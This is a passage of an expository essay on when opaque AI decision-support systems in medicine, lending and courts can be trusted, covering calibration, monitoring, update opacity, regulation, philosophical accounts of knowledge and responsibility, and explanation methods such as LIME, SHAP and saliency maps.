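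A good AUROC doesn't ensure calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every probability were halved. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. For enlarged hearts, the AUROC was 0.905, but the probabilities were overconfident.

Calibration alone also proves little. On the original ward, a program that gave every patient a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A calibrated system can also give 30% to every patient in a group where the true figure is 40% for the old and 20% for the young. Nor does calibration carry over to a ward with a different infection rate. A patient with a probability of 50% on the original ward should get about 8% on the ward where the infection is rare, even if the alarm works equally well on both.

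The system can also abstain, passing a case to the doctor when its confidence is low or when the measurements look unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 80 of them fall among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 20 errors in the remaining 800, and its error rate drops from 10% to 2.5%. The doctor must then decide those 200 hard cases without help, which is fine if she has the time.

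Abstention works less well against shortcuts. If a COVID network relies on the letter in the corner of an X-ray, it will probably make a very confident prediction, rather than abstain, when a familiar letter appears on a healthy patient's X-ray. A measure of unfamiliarity detects an X-ray of a skull more easily than an ordinary chest X-ray from a hospital whose font misleads the network.

### Keeping count after the system is switched on

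No test can cover every future patient in advance, so hospitals can keep comparing a system's outputs with what happens to patients. But a decline in performance takes time to detect. Suppose the share of infection alarms that are correct falls from 50% to 40%. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital needs about 190 alarms for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which means roughly 1,050 patients on the original ward. If the decline affects only a group that makes up 5% of patients, detecting it takes around 20 times as long.

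A successful alarm can also be recorded as a false one. This happens when the alarm leads a doctor to treat a patient before the infection takes hold, so the patient stays well. Wong and colleagues note that using a model changes the data people judge it by, and that this problem has no standard solution. For some decisions, the outcome is never recorded, such as how an applicant whom an employer rejected would have done in the job.

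### When the software changes

Developers usually respond to a decline in performance by updating the system. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) that this creates a further problem he calls update opacity, in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behavior. He thinks the usual remedies for black boxes are poorly suited to this problem, since an explanation of the current version's output doesn't show what the old version would have done with the same patient.

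Updates that change which errors a system makes matter most to the users who know it best. Imagine a doctor who has learned over a year that her alarm overreacts to patients who have just had surgery. In 1,000 cases the alarm makes 100 errors, and she catches 50 of them. An update then fixes 50 of the errors but introduces 30 new ones, among patients on dialysis, so the alarm now makes 80. She still catches half of the 50 old errors that remain, but she isn't expecting the new ones and catches none. She therefore misses 25 + 30 = 55 errors, compared with 50 before the update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated that an update can make software more accurate while making the people who work with it less accurate.

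Hatherley discusses three possible remedies. Developers could provide explanations that compare the old and new versions' outputs, give users reports that change as the system does, or design updates that avoid new errors in cases the old version got right. He finds that such updates can give up some accuracy, and that the explanations and reports give busy users more to read.

Hatherley is right that update opacity is a separate problem from ordinary opacity, because a user might have a good explanation of each version and still not know which of her habits to drop. This problem affects people who rely on the record at least as much as people who want explanations. The 300 clean cases belonged to the old version. Their value as evidence about the new one depends on how much has changed, and the user often can't tell. When Epic replaced its weighted sum with a collection of trees, the old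 record was nearly worthless as a guide to the new alarm, which happened to be better.

### Evidence at second hand

Hardly any doctors run validation studies. They see a figure in a leaflet or hear from a colleague that the hospital has looked into the system, so their trust can only be as well founded as the developer's disclosures and the tests that others require the developer to run.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Most went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA looks at test results, but it seldom asks for a randomised trial and doesn't require an explanation of each output.

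Congress exempted some decision-support software from this review in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on those recommendations. The FDA issued revised guidance on the exemption in January 2026. American law therefore treats explanations and official scrutiny as alternatives to some extent. Opaque software is supposed to be reviewed, but software may be exempt if a doctor can check its reasons. In practice, however, Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, and the agency didn't authorise its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis until 2024.

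Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks each might bring. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. This process addresses an update's safety better than its opacity, because a doctor may still not know which of her patients would get a different result from the new version.

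In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues reviewed the published summaries of 691 AI devices. Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study design, and about 95% omitted patient demographics. A doctor on a geriatric ward couldn't learn from most of them whether anyone had tested the device on people over 80. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers report results by subgroup and plan how to monitor performance after sale, but FDA guidance doesn't bind them.

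Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices as well as software for credit scoring, recruitment and courts. Providers must give the organisations that use these systems instructions stating how accurate the systems are, what could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well they perform for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any changes the provider has already planned. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot malfunctions, guard against relying on them too readily, and override them.

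Article 13 also requires that users be able to interpret a system's output, and lawyers disagree about how much explanation that takes. Neither article clearly requires a provider to explain why a network's weights produced a particular score. Most of what they require is evidence for judging whether a system is reliable, and a provider could supply nearly all of that evidence for a system that nobody can explain.

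None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants to know how often an alarm is wrong about people over 80 can require that figure in its contract with the supplier, or count the cases itself.

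## High stakes and the reasons a decision-maker owes

Even a hospital that has carefully tracked its system's results can tell a doctor only how often the system is right. If it is right 99% of the time, she will probably be right to follow it. Some philosophers think this isn't good enough when a mistake could kill the patient, because the doctor still doesn't know that the output is true. Others care more about whether she can answer for the decision afterwards than about what she knows.

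### True by luck

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Before the draw, she believes that it will lose, and it does. Her belief was true and had a probability of 99.9999%, yet most philosophers would say she didn't know the ticket would lose. If she later reads the winning number in the newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers surely misprint more than one number in a million.

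A popular explanation is that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Before the draw, a slightly different bounce of the balls could have falsified a lottery player's belief that her ticket will lose. Once she has read the result in the newspaper, her belief would be false only if something had gone wrong there, such as a misprint. So a belief can be very probable without being safe, and a good test record directly supports only the probability.

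Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, apply this idea to a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. He has evidence that the system works reliably, and what he comes to believe from its output is true. They argue that he still doesn't know it. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The system is opaque, so the doctor can't see how it arrived at its prediction.
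2. AI systems sometimes malfunction, even if they are generally reliable.
3. The doctor can't check whether the output is correct.
4. The stakes are high.
5. In these circumstances his belief could easily be false, judged from his own perspective, despite his evidence that the system is reliable.
6. Knowledge requires a belief that couldn't easily be false, judged from that perspective.
7. So the doctor doesn't know what the system has led him to believe, and is merely lucky that it is true.

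Schmidt and colleagues call the requirement in the sixth line Safety*, which differs from ordinary safety by taking the doctor's perspective into account. If the system was working perfectly that day and nothing was close to going wrong, then by the ordinary standard his belief couldn't easily have been false, so he might well know. But he can't tell that day apart from one on which another program passed on the tumour's size in the wrong units, making a 20 mm tumour look like a 2 mm one. He would see a believable percentage on the screen either way.

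Realistically, he can't check the prediction. Breast cancer can return after ten years or more, so no test can show within days whether the prediction was right, as a blood culture might for an infection. If the predicted risk is too low, the patient may go without chemotherapy that would have saved her.

The premise about high stakes is more controversial. On a traditional view, how bad a mistake would be doesn't affect whether someone knows something. It would be odd if a medical student who read the same output for homework knew the patient's risk but the doctor, with the same evidence, didn't. Philosophers who think stakes matter reply that people can ignore a remote possibility of error in homework but not in a clinic.

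The argument may also rule out too much knowledge. The doctor can't see inside the laboratory's blood analyser either, and a wrong potassium result can kill, but it seems absurd to say that he never knows a patient's potassium level. A defender could reply that the doctor can send a second sample, and that the laboratory regularly tests the analyser on samples with known values. Running a network again on the same data, by contrast, only produces the same number. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether there is a second way to check the answer, which varies from case to case.

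Opacity itself may matter less than the argument suggests. Suppose the hospital replaces the network with a small decision tree that is wrong just as often. The doctor can now read every step, but his patient's cancer may still return despite a low-risk result. Opacity affects safety only if seeing the steps would let him catch some of the errors. Sometimes it would. For example, if the tree used the tumour grade from the first biopsy, and he remembers that a later report revised the grade, he can discard the result.

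The main objection to opacity in *Data over dialogue* (2025) is that it undermines clinicians' ability to test outputs against their own knowledge and experience. The paper concludes that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes lead to better health for patients. Suppose an opaque system makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor catches none of them, while an interpretable system makes 100 errors and she catches 30. The interpretable system leaves 70 errors instead of 80, and it keeps an advantage as long as reading its reasons leads her to overrule fewer than ten correct outputs.

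### Acting without knowing

Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about knowledge, that doesn't show that the doctor acts irrationally. A doctor who gives the mild antibiotic after an infection alarm thinks there is about a 50% chance that her patient is ill, well above the 20% at which treatment becomes worthwhile. She doesn't know that the patient is ill, or think she knows. If doctors treated only the illnesses they knew their patients had, many patients would die while waiting for test results.

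Knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it, either. In an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon reads a patient's notes before removing a kidney. This puzzles a student, because the surgeon saw the patient that morning. A nurse tells him that the surgeon knows which kidney is diseased but shouldn't operate before checking. Looking at the notes takes a minute, and removing the wrong kidney would be terrible. So when the stakes are high and checking is easy, it seems that doctors should check more, even if they already know the answer.

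In 2008, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. The doctor with the antibiotic can meet this condition by reasoning from "there is a 50% chance that she is ill" instead of "she is ill". But then she has to know that the chance is 50%, and it may be very different for a patient unlike those in the test set. *Beyond Automation* raises the similar question of whether a doctor can reasonably treat a system's probability as knowledge for a particular decision and patient.

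Often she needs to know much less than the exact probability. If she should treat above 20% and the system gives 50%, the decision is the same even if the true figure is 30%. If the drug is the toxic one, with a threshold of 80%, and the system gives 83%, a small error could reverse the decision. She therefore needs better evidence for the 83% than for the 50%, partly because the drug is dangerous and partly because the output is close to the threshold, which would matter even in a trivial decision.

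### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

Courts have a related problem, illustrated here by an example adapted from one the legal scholar Charles Nesson published in 1979. Of a hundred prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one stands aside. A camera records the attack, but the picture is too poor to identify anyone. Prosecutors pick one of the hundred and charge him. On this evidence he is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people think a jury should convict him. The same jury might well convict on the testimony of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time. Philosophers call evidence like the recording bare statistical evidence.

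The jury's reluctance doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. If courts convicted all hundred prisoners on the recording, one conviction would be wrong, compared with about five if they convicted a hundred people on the word of such eyewitnesses. So if the reluctance is justified, it must be for a reason other than the error rate.

The philosopher Martin Smith suggests that the difference is whether we would need an explanation if the evidence were misleading. If the eyewitness is wrong, something must explain the mistake, such as bad light or a grudge. If the prisoner turns out to be the one who stood aside, nothing needs explaining, because somebody had to be. Smith says that evidence gives "normic support" to a conclusion when an error would need this sort of explanation. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point instead to incentives. If courts convict on the recording alone, the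 prisoner who stands aside is convicted anyway, so nobody in the yard has a legal reason to behave well.

In *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) apply Smith's account to software used in two American cases. In *State v. Loomis*, the judge saw a COMPAS score for the defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing him. In *People v. Chubbs*, police found a suspect in an old murder by searching a DNA database, and software calculated the strength of the match. They see a problem with predictions of reoffending that rest on bare statistical evidence, but argue that software's evidence about DNA can sometimes be evidence about the individual. So a court can't dismiss evidence as merely statistical because a computer expressed it as a probability.

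The two cases differ in how the evidence relates to the person. DNA from the scene is a trace that someone left there, so if the suspect matches but wasn't the source, we would expect an explanation such as contamination, a close relative or an extraordinary coincidence. A reoffending score describes how people with similar records have behaved. Many people with high scores never offend again, and none of those cases needs a special explanation.

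Explaining the software would not solve this problem. Suppose the judge learns that the defendant's score is high because he is 19 and has two previous arrests. She now knows which group the software put him in, but the evidence is still about how often members of that group reoffend. A printed table of reoffending rates by age and number of arrests would have the same defect, even though it is completely transparent.

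It is also doubtful that the problem carries over to medicine. British guidelines recommend offering statins to people with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Most people just above that threshold would have had neither, but the offer is not an accusation, and they can decline it. Bare statistics seem objectionable mainly when they are used to blame people or take something away from them because of what others like them have done. This objection applies to sentencing and accusations of fraud, and perhaps to rejecting a job applicant, but hardly to taking a blood culture.

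### Who answers for the decision

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects an applicant called April because she is a Black woman. Other people can rightly blame him, and April may be able to sue. If the company instead uses a fully automated hiring system that ranks April last for the same reason, the wrong done to her seems much the same, but no person excluded her, so there may be nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004.

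Baum and colleagues argue that if nobody could have foreseen a system's discrimination, nobody may be responsible for it even indirectly, including the people who built or bought the system. They add that if only the developer is responsible, the many companies that use the system have little incentive to be careful. They conclude that a person who is directly responsible should often make the decision, with the software only recommending.

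Putting Herbert back in charge isn't enough, because people must be aware of what they are doing to be responsible for it in the relevant sense. Baum and colleagues note that someone can be responsible for an action under one description but not under another. If Herbert follows an unexplained recommendation, he may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her, since he didn't know that her race affected the ranking. They therefore argue that he needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives the reasons for it, as a colleague would.

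Their argument relies especially on cases in which the user and the system disagree. Each may have information that the other lacks. Suppose the system strongly recommends an applicant because of her sales record at her last company. Herbert has doubts about her but can't say why the system would be wrong. He knows that the company invented its sales figures, but this fact isn't in the system's data. If he learns that the recommendation is based on her sales record, he will see the problem at once. Otherwise, he may never connect the two facts, and it would be unfair to blame him for hiring her.

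The argument works for disagreements like this one, but it is less clear that a user always needs reasons to be responsible. The scientist who had a network count cells could answer for her choice of method because she had tested it. Herbert could similarly have the company audit the system, and if the audit shows that it ranks equally qualified Black women lower, he can be blamed for using it anyway. An audit would help April much less, because even if it found that only one rejection in a hundred rested on something irrelevant, Herbert couldn't tell her whether hers was one of them.

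Keeping a person in charge can also become a way to shift blame onto that person. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, an approach borrowed from engineering. If a doctor has 30 seconds per case and no access to the reasons, her approval adds little beyond making her the person named in a complaint. She has a fair defence under Baum and colleagues' argument, because she can't be fully to blame for a flaw she had no way of noticing.

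According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), using an opaque system can be legally negligent if its opacity makes it unpredictable and users can foresee that this may lead to dangerous outcomes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor could in principle also be liable for not using a high-performing device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. On its account, liability depends on whether her decision-making as a whole fell short of what people could reasonably expect in the circumstances.

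By that standard, a doctor who relies on unexplained advice isn't necessarily careless. She has been diligent if she knew how the alarm had performed on patients like hers, looked for signs that contradicted it, and ordered a culture where there was time, even if she can't say what set the alarm off. Having a good explanation on the screen wouldn't make her diligent if she didn't read it.

### Reasons a doctor can argue with

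Responsibility is mostly about what happens after a mistake. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that reasons also help doctors make better decisions. In their example, a doctor plans to give treatment X, but a transparent model recommends treatment Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns that people of that ethnicity more often have genes that predispose them to a disease she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

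This patient would also have received treatment Y if she had simply deferred to an opaque model. But she has now learned something that may help her with the next patient, even when the model isn't available. Lim and colleagues give a real example. A predictive model linked creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to how well some patients did after cardiac arrest. This led to a new score, which includes creatinine, for deciding who should be put on a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs.

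A reason can also show that the model is wrong. The doctor may find that the connection with ethnicity is a coincidence in the training data, or doesn't apply to this patient. With an opaque model, she knows only that her judgment differs from its output. She can go with whichever has the better record, but she still won't know which is wrong in this case or why.

Doctors may accept a model's reasons too easily because they are good at thinking of explanations. If the model picked up an accidental link between ethnicity and disease, a well-read doctor can probably think of a gene that might explain it. There was also a sensible explanation for why some drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats should work, but they killed people. A reason from a model is therefore a hypothesis to check, and many doctors won't have time to check it.

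Lim and colleagues don't claim that transparency is necessary, or even that hospitals should prefer it all things considered, since an opaque model may be more accurate or faster. Their argument covers only models that people can read directly and models whose explanations closely match how they work. They leave open whether any worthwhile black box has such explanations.

Explanations help even less in an emergency, because a doctor running a resuscitation has no time to follow one up by, for example, looking up the genetics of the patient's ethnic group. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) argue in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that when minutes matter, a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a worse-designed system with explanations, because explanation methods still make errors.

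### Justified without being explained

Julian Savulescu also co-wrote *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), which is considerably more permissive about opacity. It argues that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

They rely on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, whether or not it was a good reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of the action. When the consultant sent a patient home because the ward was full, the full ward was her motivating reason. The patient's normal temperature, which she mentioned only afterwards, may still have been a normative reason for sending him home. Explaining a decision requires giving the motivating reasons, but normative reasons are enough to justify it.

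Babic and colleagues think that explanation methods are supposed to provide something like the software's motivating reasons but can't. A justification doesn't have this problem. On the account they find promising, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how the benefits and harms of using it are expected to be distributed among people. For a system that allocates donated organs, this means asking whether the resulting distribution of organs is fair. That question concerns factors such as medical need and waiting times, and inspecting the model's weights wouldn't answer it.

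They also compare the use of a model with an appeal. When American appeals judges review a trial, they check whether there were legal errors and whether the reasons given are sound. They don't try to discover the trial judge's true motives, and different lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct result.

The comparison with appeals also shows the difficulty, because the trial judge has at least given reasons. An infection alarm comes with none, so the doctor has to supply them. If she can justify the antibiotic from the patient's chart, she hardly needed the alarm. Otherwise, her only normative reason is that half of the patients who set it off have an infection. But the alarm may also prompt her to check the chart again and notice a falling blood pressure that she had missed. The alarm has then been useful, and her decision has an ordinary medical justification that doesn't depend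 on anyone explaining the software.

Babic and colleagues offer another example, a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would stop trusting it. The example shows, as they intend, that transparency is not sufficient for trust. But it is awkward for the view that a justification can do without an explanation, because people discover the unfairness by reading the algorithm. If it were a neural network, the pattern of who received organs would look fine unless someone thought to compare patients by the colour and type of their cars.

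Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two views. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she must also have an explanation of why the system produced that output. Holm accepts that validation may be enough in some cases, but argues that it is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together.

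To show this, Holm uses an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can tell her about the side effects and that the system is very accurate, but can't tell her why this operation is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Holm thinks this doesn't give the two of them enough to deliberate properly.

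She may not need an explanation of the *software*, though. Suppose the system said that her chance of the cancer returning within ten years was 4% with the operation and 7% with a smaller one. She could then weigh three percentage points against losing both breasts, which a bare ranking wouldn't let her do, even if she knew nothing about the model's weights. Patients often use such figures from clinical trials to choose between treatments.

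An explanation could add information that the two percentages lack. If the system's recommendation depended mainly on an inherited mutation, she would want to know that her ovaries and her sister might be at risk too. If it depended on her age, she might ask whether anyone had considered how fit she is. What she is owed depends on what would help her decide, and in many cases she will need better numbers for each option before she needs reasons for the ranking.

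Holm also points out that a treatment decision rests partly on the patient's values, which a prediction does not include. A patient may refuse the treatment with the best survival rate because it would end her career as a violinist, or because of her religion, and a more accurate prediction would not make her choice wrong. A system that outputs "operate" instead of a probability therefore relies on an assumption about what matters to her, and the doctor needs to know at least that about the system.

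### What a refused applicant can demand

Unlike the software's user, the person affected by a decision may want an explanation in order to challenge it. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that when a system denies someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole and nobody can explain why, that person has no meaningful avenue for appeal. This is slightly too strong, since the person could still ask a human to make a new decision. But someone denied a loan wouldn't know whether to bring payslips or proof that an old debt wasn't theirs.

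In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets people who are subject to certain important decisions made solely by automated means demand human involvement, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives them access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules can apply to a decision-support system even when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

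The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, resisted disclosing how it worked, arguing that the method was a trade secret.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company can't withhold information simply by claiming that it contains trade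 secrets. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

A lender can comply with this ruling without knowing what any weight in its network means. It can take a refused application, raise the monthly income by 300 euros, run it through the network again and see whether the answer changes. The ruling therefore stops lenders from using secrecy as an excuse without making neural networks unlawful. Such a test may not show what actually produced the refusal, but that is a separate problem.

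Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right designed for decisions that people make with the help of software. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

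Article 86 covers the systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, courts and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic software is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it. A patient with breast cancer will usually have to rely on the GDPR or her country's rules about informed consent.

It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the duties for high-risk systems, so the right appears to exist already. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Until then, an applicant who invokes Article 86 can expect a dispute over whether it covers her yet.

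An explanation that helps someone contest a decision may give nobody grounds to trust the system. Suppose a bank tells an applicant it refused her because its records show an unpaid loan. She proves that the loan belonged to someone with the same name, and the bank reverses its decision. She has successfully contested the decision, but neither she nor the loan officer has learned how often the score is right about people whose records are correct. Conversely, if the bank had tested the score on 100,000 borrowers and found it extremely accurate, the loan officer would have good grounds to rely on it, but the applicant would still be entitled to ask about the unpaid loan.

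Contested decisions become evidence of errors when someone collects them. If 40 of 1,000 refused applicants show that their records were wrong, the bank knows that at least 4% of its refusals rested on bad data. The true share is probably higher, because some people with good grounds to appeal will have gone to another bank instead.

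## What explanation methods reveal about a decision

A lender that raises a refused applicant's income by 300 euros and runs the application again is using a simple explanation method. Researchers have developed many others for models that classify or score. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model has produced its output. Anyone who reads such an explanation needs to know whether it is faithful, that is, whether it describes what actually produced the output. (Language models that write out their own reasons raise the same question in a different form.)

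A very small alarm can show how the methods differ. It uses only two features, age and blood pressure, and for one elderly patient with low blood pressure it predicts a 60% risk of infection. Its developers also work out what it predicts when they withhold one feature or both:

| What the alarm knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Age | 20% |
| Blood pressure | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

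Together, the two features raise the prediction by 50 percentage points. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a share of this rise, and there is more than one sensible way to calculate the shares.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near the case in question. The procedure has five steps:

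1. Describe the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original case.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best fits those outputs, and show the user its coefficients.

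LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the original model f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity.

The small alarm has only four possible copies, so no random sampling is needed. If the complete case has weight 1, the copies with one feature missing have weight 1/2, and the copy with both missing has weight 1/4, the best-fitting sum starts at about 1% and adds 23 points for age and 33 for blood pressure. The total is about 58%, close to the real prediction of 60%. With equal weights, age would get 20 points and blood pressure 30, so the explanation depends partly on the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with the alarm.

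In larger cases, the explanation also depends on which copies the software happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty this causes. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered LIME fairly robust to this uncertainty because it gives distant copies little weight.

LIME was most clearly useful on a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on ordinary websites about the two subjects, and it labeled only 57.3% correctly. A second version, trained after they had removed many of these misleading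 words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the version that did worse on the websites.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. LIME highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, which made the snow easy to notice. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards.

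Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that they knew which features, at most ten, each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people need it for complicated ones. They acknowledge that if a model behaves irregularly even close to the case being explained, there may be no simple sum that is faithful to it. Removing patches of a photograph also cannot explain why a model labels it "retro" if the reason is its sepia tone.

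### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which divides the rise in a prediction among the features. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

If the developers reveal the patient's age first, the prediction rises from 10% to 20%, and revealing blood pressure then raises it to 60%, so age adds 10 points and blood pressure adds 40. If they reveal blood pressure first, it adds 20 points and age adds 30. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages each feature's contributions across the two orders. Age receives (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and blood pressure receives (40 + 20)/2 = 30, which sum to the total rise of 50 points.

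The general formula for the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's prediction when it is given only those features. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is how much the prediction changes when i is added to S. For age, S is either empty or contains only blood pressure, and the first bracket is 1/2 in both cases, so age's share is ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20.

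Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. The shares should add up to the prediction, which LIME's 58% fails to do. A missing feature should get a share of zero. If developers change a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its share shouldn't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have all three properties.

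A real system with thirty measurements has 2³⁰ possible groups of them, more than a billion, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of these groups. Most models also can't run with a measurement missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. A common shortcut treats the measurements as independent, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic.

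Even exact shares don't show how features interact. Suppose another alarm predicts 10% with neither feature, 30% with age, 40% with blood pressure and 60% with both. Its shares are also 20 points for age and 30 for blood pressure. But if the doctor discards the blood pressure reading as worthless, this alarm's prediction falls to 30%, while the original alarm's falls to 20%. They differ because the original alarm's prediction rises more when age and low blood pressure are combined than the sum of their separate effects.

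The numbers also describe the model rather than the illness. A share of 30 points doesn't mean that low blood pressure causes infection. A severe infection lowers blood pressure, and a drug that raised it could reduce the alarm's score without curing the infection. The shares also don't show whether the 60% is right. If a nurse put the cuff on badly and got a low reading from a patient whose blood pressure is normal, SHAP still gives that reading 30 points, and the total still comes to 50. The explanation may prompt the doctor to take the reading again, which would expose the mistake.

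### Saliency maps

An X-ray has too many pixels to list each one's share in the decision, so saliency methods colour the image to show which parts mattered. The simplest method calculates each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate all the gradients at once by back-propagation, the method also used to train neural networks.

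Gradients can mislead when a network is already almost certain. Changing one pixel then hardly affects the score, so even an important pixel can look irrelevant. A method called integrated gradients therefore starts from a blank image, fades the real one in, and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way. For a pixel with value x in the real image and x₀ in the blank one,

attribution = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ gradient at (x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

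where α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full image). Other methods try to produce clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies, guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's late layers.

These maps all show which parts of an image mattered, but not how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look nearly the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

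### Counterfactuals

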